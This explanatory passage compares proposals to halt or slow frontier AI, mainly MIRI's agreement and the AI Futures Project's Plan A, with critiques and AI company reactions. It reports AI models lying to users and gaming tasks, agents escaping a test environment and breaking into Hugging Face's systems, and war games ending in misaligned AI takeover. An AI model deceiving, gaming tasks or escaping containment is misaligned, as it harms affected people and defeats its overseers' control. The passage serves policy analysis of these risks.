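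The evidence in the MIRI paper partly supports its critics. Scher and colleagues cite cases in which models lied to users or exploited flaws in a task to score well without doing it, and they note that reasoning models are especially prone to this. They argue for a halt because these cases show that today's training methods fail to produce trustworthy systems. But researchers found these faults by studying capable models, and a halt some years earlier would have hidden some of them. The agreement would preserve existing models, so researchers could keep studying their faults.

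The underlying disagreement is whether any AI system could be capable enough to help with the hardest parts of alignment and still be safe to use. MIRI's defenders generally think that a system that capable would already be too dangerous, while the advocates of Plan A think there is a range of capability in which systems would be both useful and safe enough. No exemption in the agreement would settle this, because the answer depends on how hard alignment is and how well control works.

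### How the halt would end

Advocates of Plan A also complained that the MIRI agreement has no plan for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues do list possible conditions in the explanatory part of the paper: a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several years, an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add others, such as measures against unemployment and the concentration of power. The articles, as MIRI summarises them, describe how to amend the agreement and provide for a review conference every three years, but do not specify when the parties should lift the limits.

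A defender of the agreement replied that it creates a body that can change the rules, and that this body could decide what to do once researchers produced credible safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. He thought any more specific plan would be made up, and that people who knew more should decide later. He thought the plans differed little except in what governments would aim for once they had stopped the race.

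The Plan A advocate answered that if the governing body began approving AI development, the world would be back in something like Plan A. He would accept safety cases that relied on control, whereas MIRI wants much more assurance. He also thought it fair to say that a plan that slowed safety research on current types of AI lacked a good way out.

The second part of his answer is the stronger one, and the MIRI paper contains an argument for it. Scher and colleagues expect the most difficult alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, where humanity could not recover from a failure. During a halt, researchers could build a record of success only on weaker models, and if those models lack the hardest problems, that record would not show that the methods work on a superintelligence. The paper's main condition for ending the halt would then be hard to meet, however long the halt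 lasted.

Some supporters of a halt would instead wait until humans are better able to solve the problem. The defender understood MIRI to want superintelligence eventually, but only after people had found ways to raise human intelligence considerably. The Plan A advocate was sympathetic to waiting and said he would like to do it "in a good world", but he doubted whether an agreement could last that long.

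### Whether a long halt would hold

The Plan A advocate said the risk of collapse was his main reason for preferring a different plan. His group had run several war games, in which participants play governments and companies, with an agreement like MIRI's in force. He reported that the agreement often broke down, though he thought negotiators could make it harder to leave. The defender asked how it broke down. The games are weak evidence because their outcomes depend on what the organisers and players assume about governments, and the advocate did not say how many games ended that way or why.

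Other critics gave reasons that do not depend on the games. In comments on the essay *shut it down vs controlled takeoff*, published before the MIRI agreement, one participant listed ways a halt might end. A new leader might take power through an election or a death, or the balance of power between countries might shift. Verification could also become harder as states got better at hiding data centres, or as researchers made progress through small experiments that inspectors could not prevent. The participant thought governments were more likely to manage a slow, supervised transition to superintelligence than to maintain a halt until more intelligent humans had grown up. If a halt ended suddenly after some years, the world might face much the same danger as without it.

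Another commenter doubted that governments would stop. Most people in power are over 50, and some might expect superintelligence to produce medical advances that would save them from dying of old age. Even relatively optimistic experts put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at around 20%, and the commenter feared that such leaders would privately accept those odds. Others replied that most people would not accept even a 5% risk of destroying the world for a better life, and that many leaders have children. One also doubted that leaders would believe in radically longer lives. The commenter agreed these were good points but still expected secret government projects.

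Raemon, who wrote the essay under that name, argued that a halt would at least be simpler to agree on. Both plans start with governments gathering AI chips in places that other countries can inspect, which is already an enormous political step. A supervised slowdown then needs an international body that can distinguish safe training runs from unsafe ones and resist pressure from companies and officials who want favours. A ban on all large runs needs fewer such judgements. Raemon admitted that a ban on algorithmic research, which the MIRI agreement contains, would bring back some of the same problems. He considered a supervised slowdown much better than the present race.

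*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* argues that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off than before, because governments might have used up the political will to act and lost their lead over other countries while the stock of compute grew. The author still thought a simple slowdown was probably better than nothing. Limits on chip production might slow the growth in compute, but governments would still find it hard to recover the lost political will.

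Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a halt as long as necessary "may not be practical", and that leaders might have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their defenders point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined it in 1985 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so even a determined violator took 21 years. A similar delay in AI would be valuable if researchers used it well.

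The Non-Proliferation Treaty's full record is less encouraging for a halt. The notes to the September draft acknowledge that the treaty did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they compare a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, even one such failure would be too many, and the treaty had four in about half a century. The objection that long halts collapse is mainly about how governments behave, and drafters can reduce the danger only a little, for instance by making withdrawal slower and its consequences heavier.

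### Defining forbidden research

Article VIII, which contains the research ban, is the least developed part of the text. Its vaguest clause covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". The technical body would either review or prohibit research that the article covers. Applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted.

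One reader, who welcomed the attempt to ban research and had no better suggestion, summarised the article as a committee that decides what counts as research on artificial general intelligence, after which that research is illegal. A drafter replied that the team had no good answers about the article's details and might work on them next, but Scher's 2026 paper did not settle them.

The reader also pointed to a lawyer's essay on the problem with defining a ban on AGI by its outcome. The September draft, for example, defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no court could test a system against that definition before it was too late. To deal with this, the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would then only have to prove that a run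 exceeded a numerical limit.

The research ban has no numerical threshold. Scientists would need to know in advance whether an idea might "significantly" raise capabilities, and often nobody knows until someone has tried it. MIRI's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produced it. That law covers a fairly narrow subject, while ideas about training neural networks are useful in almost every field that uses AI. A list of permitted research helps because scientists could rely on it, but they would need approval for anything new.

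The wording could also prevent measures that other advocates of a pause want. The hardwired pause needs inference-only chips, and some of these would be more efficient AI chips, which Article VIII restricts, so negotiators would have to write an exemption. Drafters can fix gaps like this one. The technical body could reduce the vagueness about training methods by publishing examples, but some vagueness would remain because the dangerous methods are the ones that nobody has discovered yet.

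No international lawyer appears to have published a review of the agreement's articles. The few technical surveys that discuss it by name focus on compute limits and verification.

### Sanctions and states outside the agreement

Critics have called the enforcement articles both too weak and too aggressive. One critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compared its call for a treaty to asking a homeowners' association for a stern resolution against violence in the neighbourhood. When asked for a better idea, the critic had none that seemed achievable, and gave a world government as an example of what the threat would require. A reader of the November paper thought clear sanctions were extremely important and wanted more specific ones.

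The MIRI agreement includes sanctions. A member accused of a violation would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Executive Council confirmed the violation, it could impose more monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. If a state or group had a superintelligence project, members could restrict its trade and visas, freeze its assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. If they resorted to a military or cyber operation, they would have to explain it publicly and stop once the project had ended.

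The more serious weakness is that the United States and China could presumably each use a veto to block a finding that they had broken the rules. The September draft, with its 15 seats and majority votes, would have allowed a finding against either of them. The change made the agreement easier for the two countries to accept, but their compliance now depends mainly on each fearing the other's reaction.

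The same reader called the idea of regulating countries that had not signed "absolutely wild politically". Some countries would regard it as a violation of the international order or a power grab. Under international law, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, and the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. MIRI cites the Security Council's power to authorise force as a precedent. But under the MIRI agreement, members could attack on the basis of credible evidence, and the Executive Council would review afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. The Executive Council would initially consist of the two countries most able to carry out such attacks.

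Yudkowsky, who made a similar proposal in a 2023 article for Time, accepts that an alliance prepared to strike countries outside it is extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, and thinks that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Some historians disagree, because Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme after the attack. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) moves away from the comparison with non-proliferation treaties and presents the agreement as a defensive military alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

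That comparison explains why members might act together, but it does not give them authority over countries that doubt the threat. The case for force rests on the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If governments accepted this claim, they could plausibly describe an attack on such a project as self-defence. Otherwise the attack would look like two great powers protecting their lead in AI. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on the same change of belief, arguing that a country that understood the danger would have little reason to break a treaty.

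The MIRI drafters expect countries to join mainly because of incentives. Members would have access to AI chips for running existing models, while countries that refused to join would face export controls and the risk that members would disrupt their projects. The September draft more bluntly barred non-members from owning AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. These incentives might persuade many smaller countries, which depend on imported chips, but a state that suspected Washington and Beijing of wanting a monopoly would find support for its suspicion in the text.

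The reader also asked why a superpower would permanently give authority to such a body. The text allows withdrawal, but a departing state would have to give up the means to pursue superintelligence. One of the drafters answered that the team had no particular expertise on withdrawal and little confidence in the terms it had written. The drafter assumed that at least some world leaders would be seriously worried about superintelligence before anyone signed, and that refusing to join or leaving would then not be very attractive.

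## The rival plan AI 2040: Plan A and the objections to it

Several critics of the MIRI agreement wanted governments to supervise AI development instead of stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for such supervision. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a year-by-year story up to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. The group's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, took the same form. In it, a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or rule by a tiny group. The group calls the new story "a recommendation, not a prediction".

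*AI 2040: Plan A* is a story built around a deal between the United States and China that does much of what the treaty drafts do, and many of the same people have compared them. Because it is a story, no government could sign it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock, who joked that he would like to open his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London.

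### The deal in the story

Kokotajlo explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026. In the story, the two countries reach their deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They declare where their AI chips are and let each other's inspectors in. Companies stop all new training runs for about six months while engineers convert the existing data centres to inference and start building new ones for training. The new data centres publish logs of everything they do.

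Training then resumes, but the deal forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. By the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and the countries pause again. They use these systems to work on alignment, and the pause can last indefinitely if the work fails. Governments also limit and trade compute allowances so that no economy more than doubles in a year. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

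The plan differs from the MIRI agreement of Scher and colleagues in three main ways. Factories would keep making AI chips, researchers would publish their methods instead of giving up the research, and the limit would rise over time. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. A capability ceiling is harder to define than a FLOP limit, and much of the criticism is about who would decide what it allows.

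Kokotajlo says governments could start without new technology, by sending people into data centres to check that the chips are cold and switched off. That would interrupt AI services, so he would rather have monitoring devices and inference-only conversion kits ready beforehand. He estimates that developing them and making the first batch would cost several billion dollars.

AI 2040: Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, that would leave about 300,000 untraced, compared with the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect. Alexander reports the plan's calculation that a secret project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies,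 which have far more chips, to do it within months. On that view, hidden projects are a reason to want a deal sooner. But he accepts that a hidden project would probably take much of its progress from other projects, whose published research it could use.

### Why the authors did not choose a halt

AI 2040: Plan A considers five plans. In Plan D companies race, in Plan C the leading American developers give up part of their lead to be more cautious, and in Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals to gain time. Plan S shuts down the development of new AI, and Plan A slows it down.

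As in the dispute over the MIRI agreement, the authors reject Plan S mainly because they expect any agreement to collapse eventually. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The authors would therefore use the time under a deal to make AI both safer and more capable, and finish before the deal broke down. The same record counts against Plan A, although a deal that must last ten or fifteen years is easier to imagine than one that must last fifty.

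Kokotajlo gives two more reasons to allow some progress rather than halt. The first is that governments can keep their open projects ahead of a possible secret one, whereas under a halt even a slow secret project would eventually pass everyone else. The second is that human-level AI would bring large economic benefits, and he thinks it would be weak enough to control.

Kokotajlo also draws on about a hundred war games that his group has run. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these ended better on average. In one recent game that ended badly, the players restricted compute without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so safety research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this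 sort of failure about twice. That is weak evidence, especially since his group designed the games, but critics of a compute cap alone predict the same outcome.

The preference for Plan A is tentative. Kokotajlo says he would favour something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades. In the discussion below the announcement, one of the authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo puts the chance that governments adopt anything like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

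### Mutually assured compute destruction

Because the world keeps building chips under Plan A, the deal becomes more dangerous to break every year. Kokotajlo imagines a country that is one year away from superintelligence in 2029 and agrees to stop. By 2033 it would have so many more chips that it might need only a month. The authors want a way to take both sides back to roughly the compute they had before the deal, and they call it mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. It would work like this:

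1. Each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach. In the story, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.
2. Manufacturers design the new chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country.
3. If the United States broke the deal, China would stop sending the codes and seize the data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo expects the American staff to destroy the chips first to keep them out of Chinese hands.
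4. The United States would do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Each country would lose the chips it had added since the deal and keep its older ones.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had earlier argued that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and thought such sabotage would be relatively easy. Plan A would make it even easier, by agreement, and move the targets abroad. Kokotajlo fears that if China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, just outside Washington, it could start a world war.

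Kokotajlo wants the price of destruction to be high enough that no government would threaten it over a tariff, but not so high that a government would refuse to use it to prevent something worse. The codes and the foreign sites also back each other up, since a government that suspected the other side of hacking the chips could still send troops.

Mowshowitz quotes the sceptic Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, where the United States could easily strike them. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and could ask for a share of the computing power and some say over how AI develops in return for hosting. But he expects a long quarrel about which countries may destroy what, and thinks the negotiations could fail over it.

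### The dry tinder argument

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most developed case against this part of the plan. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry wood to study the fire. If the fire got loose, it would spread much faster than before.

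The figures come from Plan A's supplements. The world's stock of AI compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly after that. It would be about 100 times its 2030 size by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table shows how long an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take in later years, with that speedup and with two smaller assumed ones.

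| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | If the deal breaks down in 2033 | If it breaks down in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3 times (assumption) | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 2 times (assumption) | 3 months | 3 weeks |

Even on the slowest assumption, governments would have far less time to react than if they had never made the deal. Companies would publish new algorithms and a consortium of governments would forbid those it judged too dangerous, so a country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try.

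How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly raise the risk. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise slow AI research enough to prevent an explosion, a broken deal could make extinction much more likely. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are only moderately worried.

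Destroying chips is meant to deny a cheating country the compute for an intelligence explosion, but Davidson doubts that it would work. An explosion that takes days leaves little time to detect it and destroy the chips, and the country could meanwhile copy its best models to another site. He worries most about whether anyone would order the destruction. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would discourage a country from punishing the cheat, because destroying the cheat's data centres would mean losing its own.

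Plan A puts chip factories and robots, as well as data centres, in zones that the other side can destroy, because a country that kept its factories and robots could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s those zones would contain most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax its export controls on chips, and Forethought expects the pressure against destroying an economy to be far greater. It suggests, as a possible remedy, that AI systems could bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Leaders would then have to trust AI with that decision before anyone had solved alignment.

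Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the worry is reasonable. He described a future in which American companies announce that they have found a safe route to superintelligence, other governments are not quite convinced, and nobody dares to destroy the economy over something that will probably turn out well. Even then, he said, the world would have had several years to study the problem, and the remaining risk could not look very high, because otherwise the other countries would have acted.

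That answer depends on governments judging the risk correctly, and Kokotajlo calls bad decisions by regulators his "number one concern". A government might also hold back because the price was too high, even if it thought the danger was great. The price of destruction and the speed of an explosion would both rise every year, so the threat would become less believable as the need for it grew.

Davidson proposes instead to stop building chips and chip factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better algorithms. If the deal then broke down, anyone who wanted to race would need time to build the hardware first. He would start this way because governments could add chips later if better algorithms proved harder to make safe, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

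Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with such a plan. He prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI break safety methods more often than larger versions of familiar ones do, and thinks safer designs may need ten times as much compute. Forethought agrees that scaling up compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, and leans only slightly towards its own proposal.

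Forethought's variant is closer to the treaty drafts than Plan A is, because it limits hardware, as the MIRI agreement could. But the MIRI agreement also restricts research on algorithms, which Davidson would let continue. Under his plan, better algorithms would therefore quickly make a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP ineffective.

### Settling disputes short of destruction

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan describes in detail how the United States and China would threaten each other but barely covers how they would settle a disagreement. In the plan's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators think this is dangerous, but their Chinese counterparts disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until Xi agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The essayist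 asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and compares this way of settling disputes with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures exist so that the stronger side does not simply win.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. The author was open to a better procedure but considered the plan a large improvement on the present even without one. The essayist answered that the gap would put governments off signing, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival, which could use its power to destroy their data centres for other reasons. China might do so because its economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, or an unstable American president might do so on impulse.

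Forethought suggests the opposite about China. By 2040 the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Destruction would take them back to the chips they had before the deal, of which the United States would hold 80% and China 8%, so China would have a strong reason not to start the destruction. Which view is right depends on how much of each economy runs on AI by then, which nobody can know now.

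The essayist also argues that warning signs would be less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect one. The sign that an AI project had become dangerous might be a majority opinion among experts who often disagree. A government would then hesitate to act on a real danger, and its rival could suspect it of using a doubtful danger as a pretext.

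Kokotajlo expects published research to help, because rival companies would have a strong incentive to point out each other's dangerous experiments. That would reveal evidence sooner, but governments would still have to interpret it. A compute cap requires less interpretation, because inspectors can establish whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP even if they disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The MIRI agreement also has an inquiry procedure and a council, although a dispute between the United States and China could end in a veto.

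The essay also argues that China may see no need for a deal. Several of Plan A's critics share that doubt, and its authors replied that whichever side was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal.

### Surveillance and published research

*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would let governments monitor most inference as readable text, through devices attached to the optical cables in data centres. If most of the economy comes to depend on AI, governments could then read almost everything. The plan guarantees privacy to some customers, whose requests the AI companies would not store, but limits this guarantee to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would have partial protection and up to 100 billion would have none. At that scale, at most about one millionth of the total would be fully private. The plan would also ban further releases of advanced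 models that people could run on their own machines.

This is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which Kokotajlo says that data centres serving customers would work much as they do today and that those customers would have privacy. The author who answered the essay conceded that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on open models. The author also argued that every alternative except Plan S would lead to worse surveillance, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it.

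Another participant replied that governments able to carry out Plan A would always gain by omitting the privacy protection, and asked why China would agree to include it. Plan A makes it hard for either country to leave the deal, but apparently nothing would punish a government that broke its promise to its own citizens. Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that the authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian".

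A commenter on the announcement criticised the proposal to publish research from the opposite direction. The commenter feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, after which controlling the large data centres would no longer help, and wanted governments to treat AI research like secret work on radar or nuclear weapons and punish anyone who spread it.

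One Plan A author answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant raised a harder problem. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept the discoveries to themselves, both governments would learn of an efficient method, and each could use it in secret. The commenter conceded that human extinction would probably follow anyway and that secrecy would only buy time. The MIRI agreement has the same problem, because the inspectors enforcing its research ban would need to understand the banned research.

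### Supporters, sceptics and the case for a switch

Much of the praise for Plan A came from people close to the project. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked on the plan, called it a good plan for handling powerful AI, or at least the best that anyone had written up. He said governments are unlikely to adopt it, but that even a poor version would help if it kept verification and published research. Eli Tyre, also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it the most thorough plan he knew of, partly because so few others deal with the details.

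Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he did not agree with everything in the plan but found it "very thoughtful". He liked its push for transparency and for spreading AI widely, whereas other safety proposals restrict the best models to a few companies and governments. He did not endorse a deal with China or a limit on training. Mowshowitz thinks governments should study the plan seriously, without endorsing it.

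Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, rejects the plan's premise. "It all seems so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start," he wrote. He says that people who believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who do not find each other's intuitions baffling. If Lee is right, the plan would impose enormous burdens to prevent something that will not happen, and improving its verification or dispute procedure would not help. His objection applies equally to the MIRI agreement and the 2023 treaty.

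Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He calls the plan naive, but says that if superintelligence is coming by 2030, every other option is "naive squared". He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on events that would show who was right, such as unemployment above 25% or a very severe pandemic, and slow AI down only if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would honour such an agreement, since earlier warning signs have not made people stop.

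Nate Soares of MIRI wants a full halt, but he called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doubted that it would work as written. He expects that people using AI systems to help with alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and that leaders would push on when they should stop. But the work might also produce evidence that convinced them to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance, so attempting Plan A "doesn’t look completely fatal".

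The plan allows that switch because the pause in the mid-2030s has no fixed end. Governments that switched would still have thousands of times more compute than in 2030, and would have to destroy most of it or guard it for as long as the halt lasted.

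## How AI companies responded

No leading AI company appears to have commented publicly on any of the treaty drafts by name. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised parts of Plan A without endorsing a limit on training. Otherwise, company leaders have responded only to the general idea of stopping or slowing AI. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down, but they would limit what models can do or how soon companies may use them, rather than how much compute goes into training.

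### Positions before the summer of 2026

In May 2023, six months before Miotti published his treaty, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence projects. It would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. They also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how much the most advanced systems could improve each year. They thought trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be a mistake, partly because it would require something like a global surveillance regime. Their threshold resembles the lower threshold in the treaty drafts, above which projects would be monitored.

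In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In January 2026 he had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some prominent voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them.

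Anthropic has accepted a compute threshold as a way to decide which developers to regulate, rather than as a cap on training. In 2026 it proposed rules for developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Anthropic wanted to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute figure with capability thresholds, since it expects dangerous models to need less and less compute. MIRI's draft treaty is based on the same expectation, but its response is to ban research into more efficient methods.

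### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

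The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement from their official accounts. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

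The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They set no limit on training and proposed no date, body or penalty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He thought they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. Some went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

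The letter matters to the treaty drafts mainly because of the tools it asks for. A government that could confirm that every leading company had slowed down would have much of what it needed to enforce a cap. The companies also accept the drafters' premise that no single company can realistically stop alone. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the request makes sense only if companies are close to automating AI research and that automation would be very dangerous.

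Resistance goes back further at Meta and Nvidia. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly against the six-month pause in 2023, although Zhao's signature shows that opinion within Meta is divided. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that safe development should happen in the open. Neither man was responding to a treaty draft. Nvidia would have more to lose from a compute cap than any AI developer, because developers could keep selling access to existing models, while Nvidia depends on selling new chips.

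### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

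He said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are good subjects for alignment research. The Plan A advocates make the same argument against a halt. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman agreed with the essay, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

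The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November. It contains Amodei's clearest statement about a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

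The first reason counts against a pause by the United States alone, but the treaty drafts would bind China too. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes that Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Even a slowdown by the United States alone might give up less of its lead than Amodei fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy and build on American advances. On these figures, limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not erase it. The lead would be enough for a short pause but not for the decades-long one MIRI has in mind, which is why MIRI wants China to sign.

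The MIRI agreement would keep existing models in use, so the dispute over benefits is about the value of better models. Amodei and the drafters disagree most on the third reason. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks "very small", though in the essay he asserts this more than he argues for it, as Mowshowitz complains. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

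Amodei's alternative is a law for the most advanced developers in the United States. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
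3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
4. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

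Anthropic also acted on its own. It had planned to begin pretraining a new model in November but put this off until January, a wait of six weeks or more, so that staff could work on the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The company was moving more than a hundred staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens already moved. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Smaller experiments continued throughout.

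In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly low. The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants a much slower pace. Even if they are several times too low, the delays would last months, while Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many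 years.

Lifland's post is also the clearest attempt to confront a company with the drafts. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while their government negotiates either Plan A or Plan S with China, and he links to the MIRI agreement for Plan S. Amodei does not appear to have replied.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

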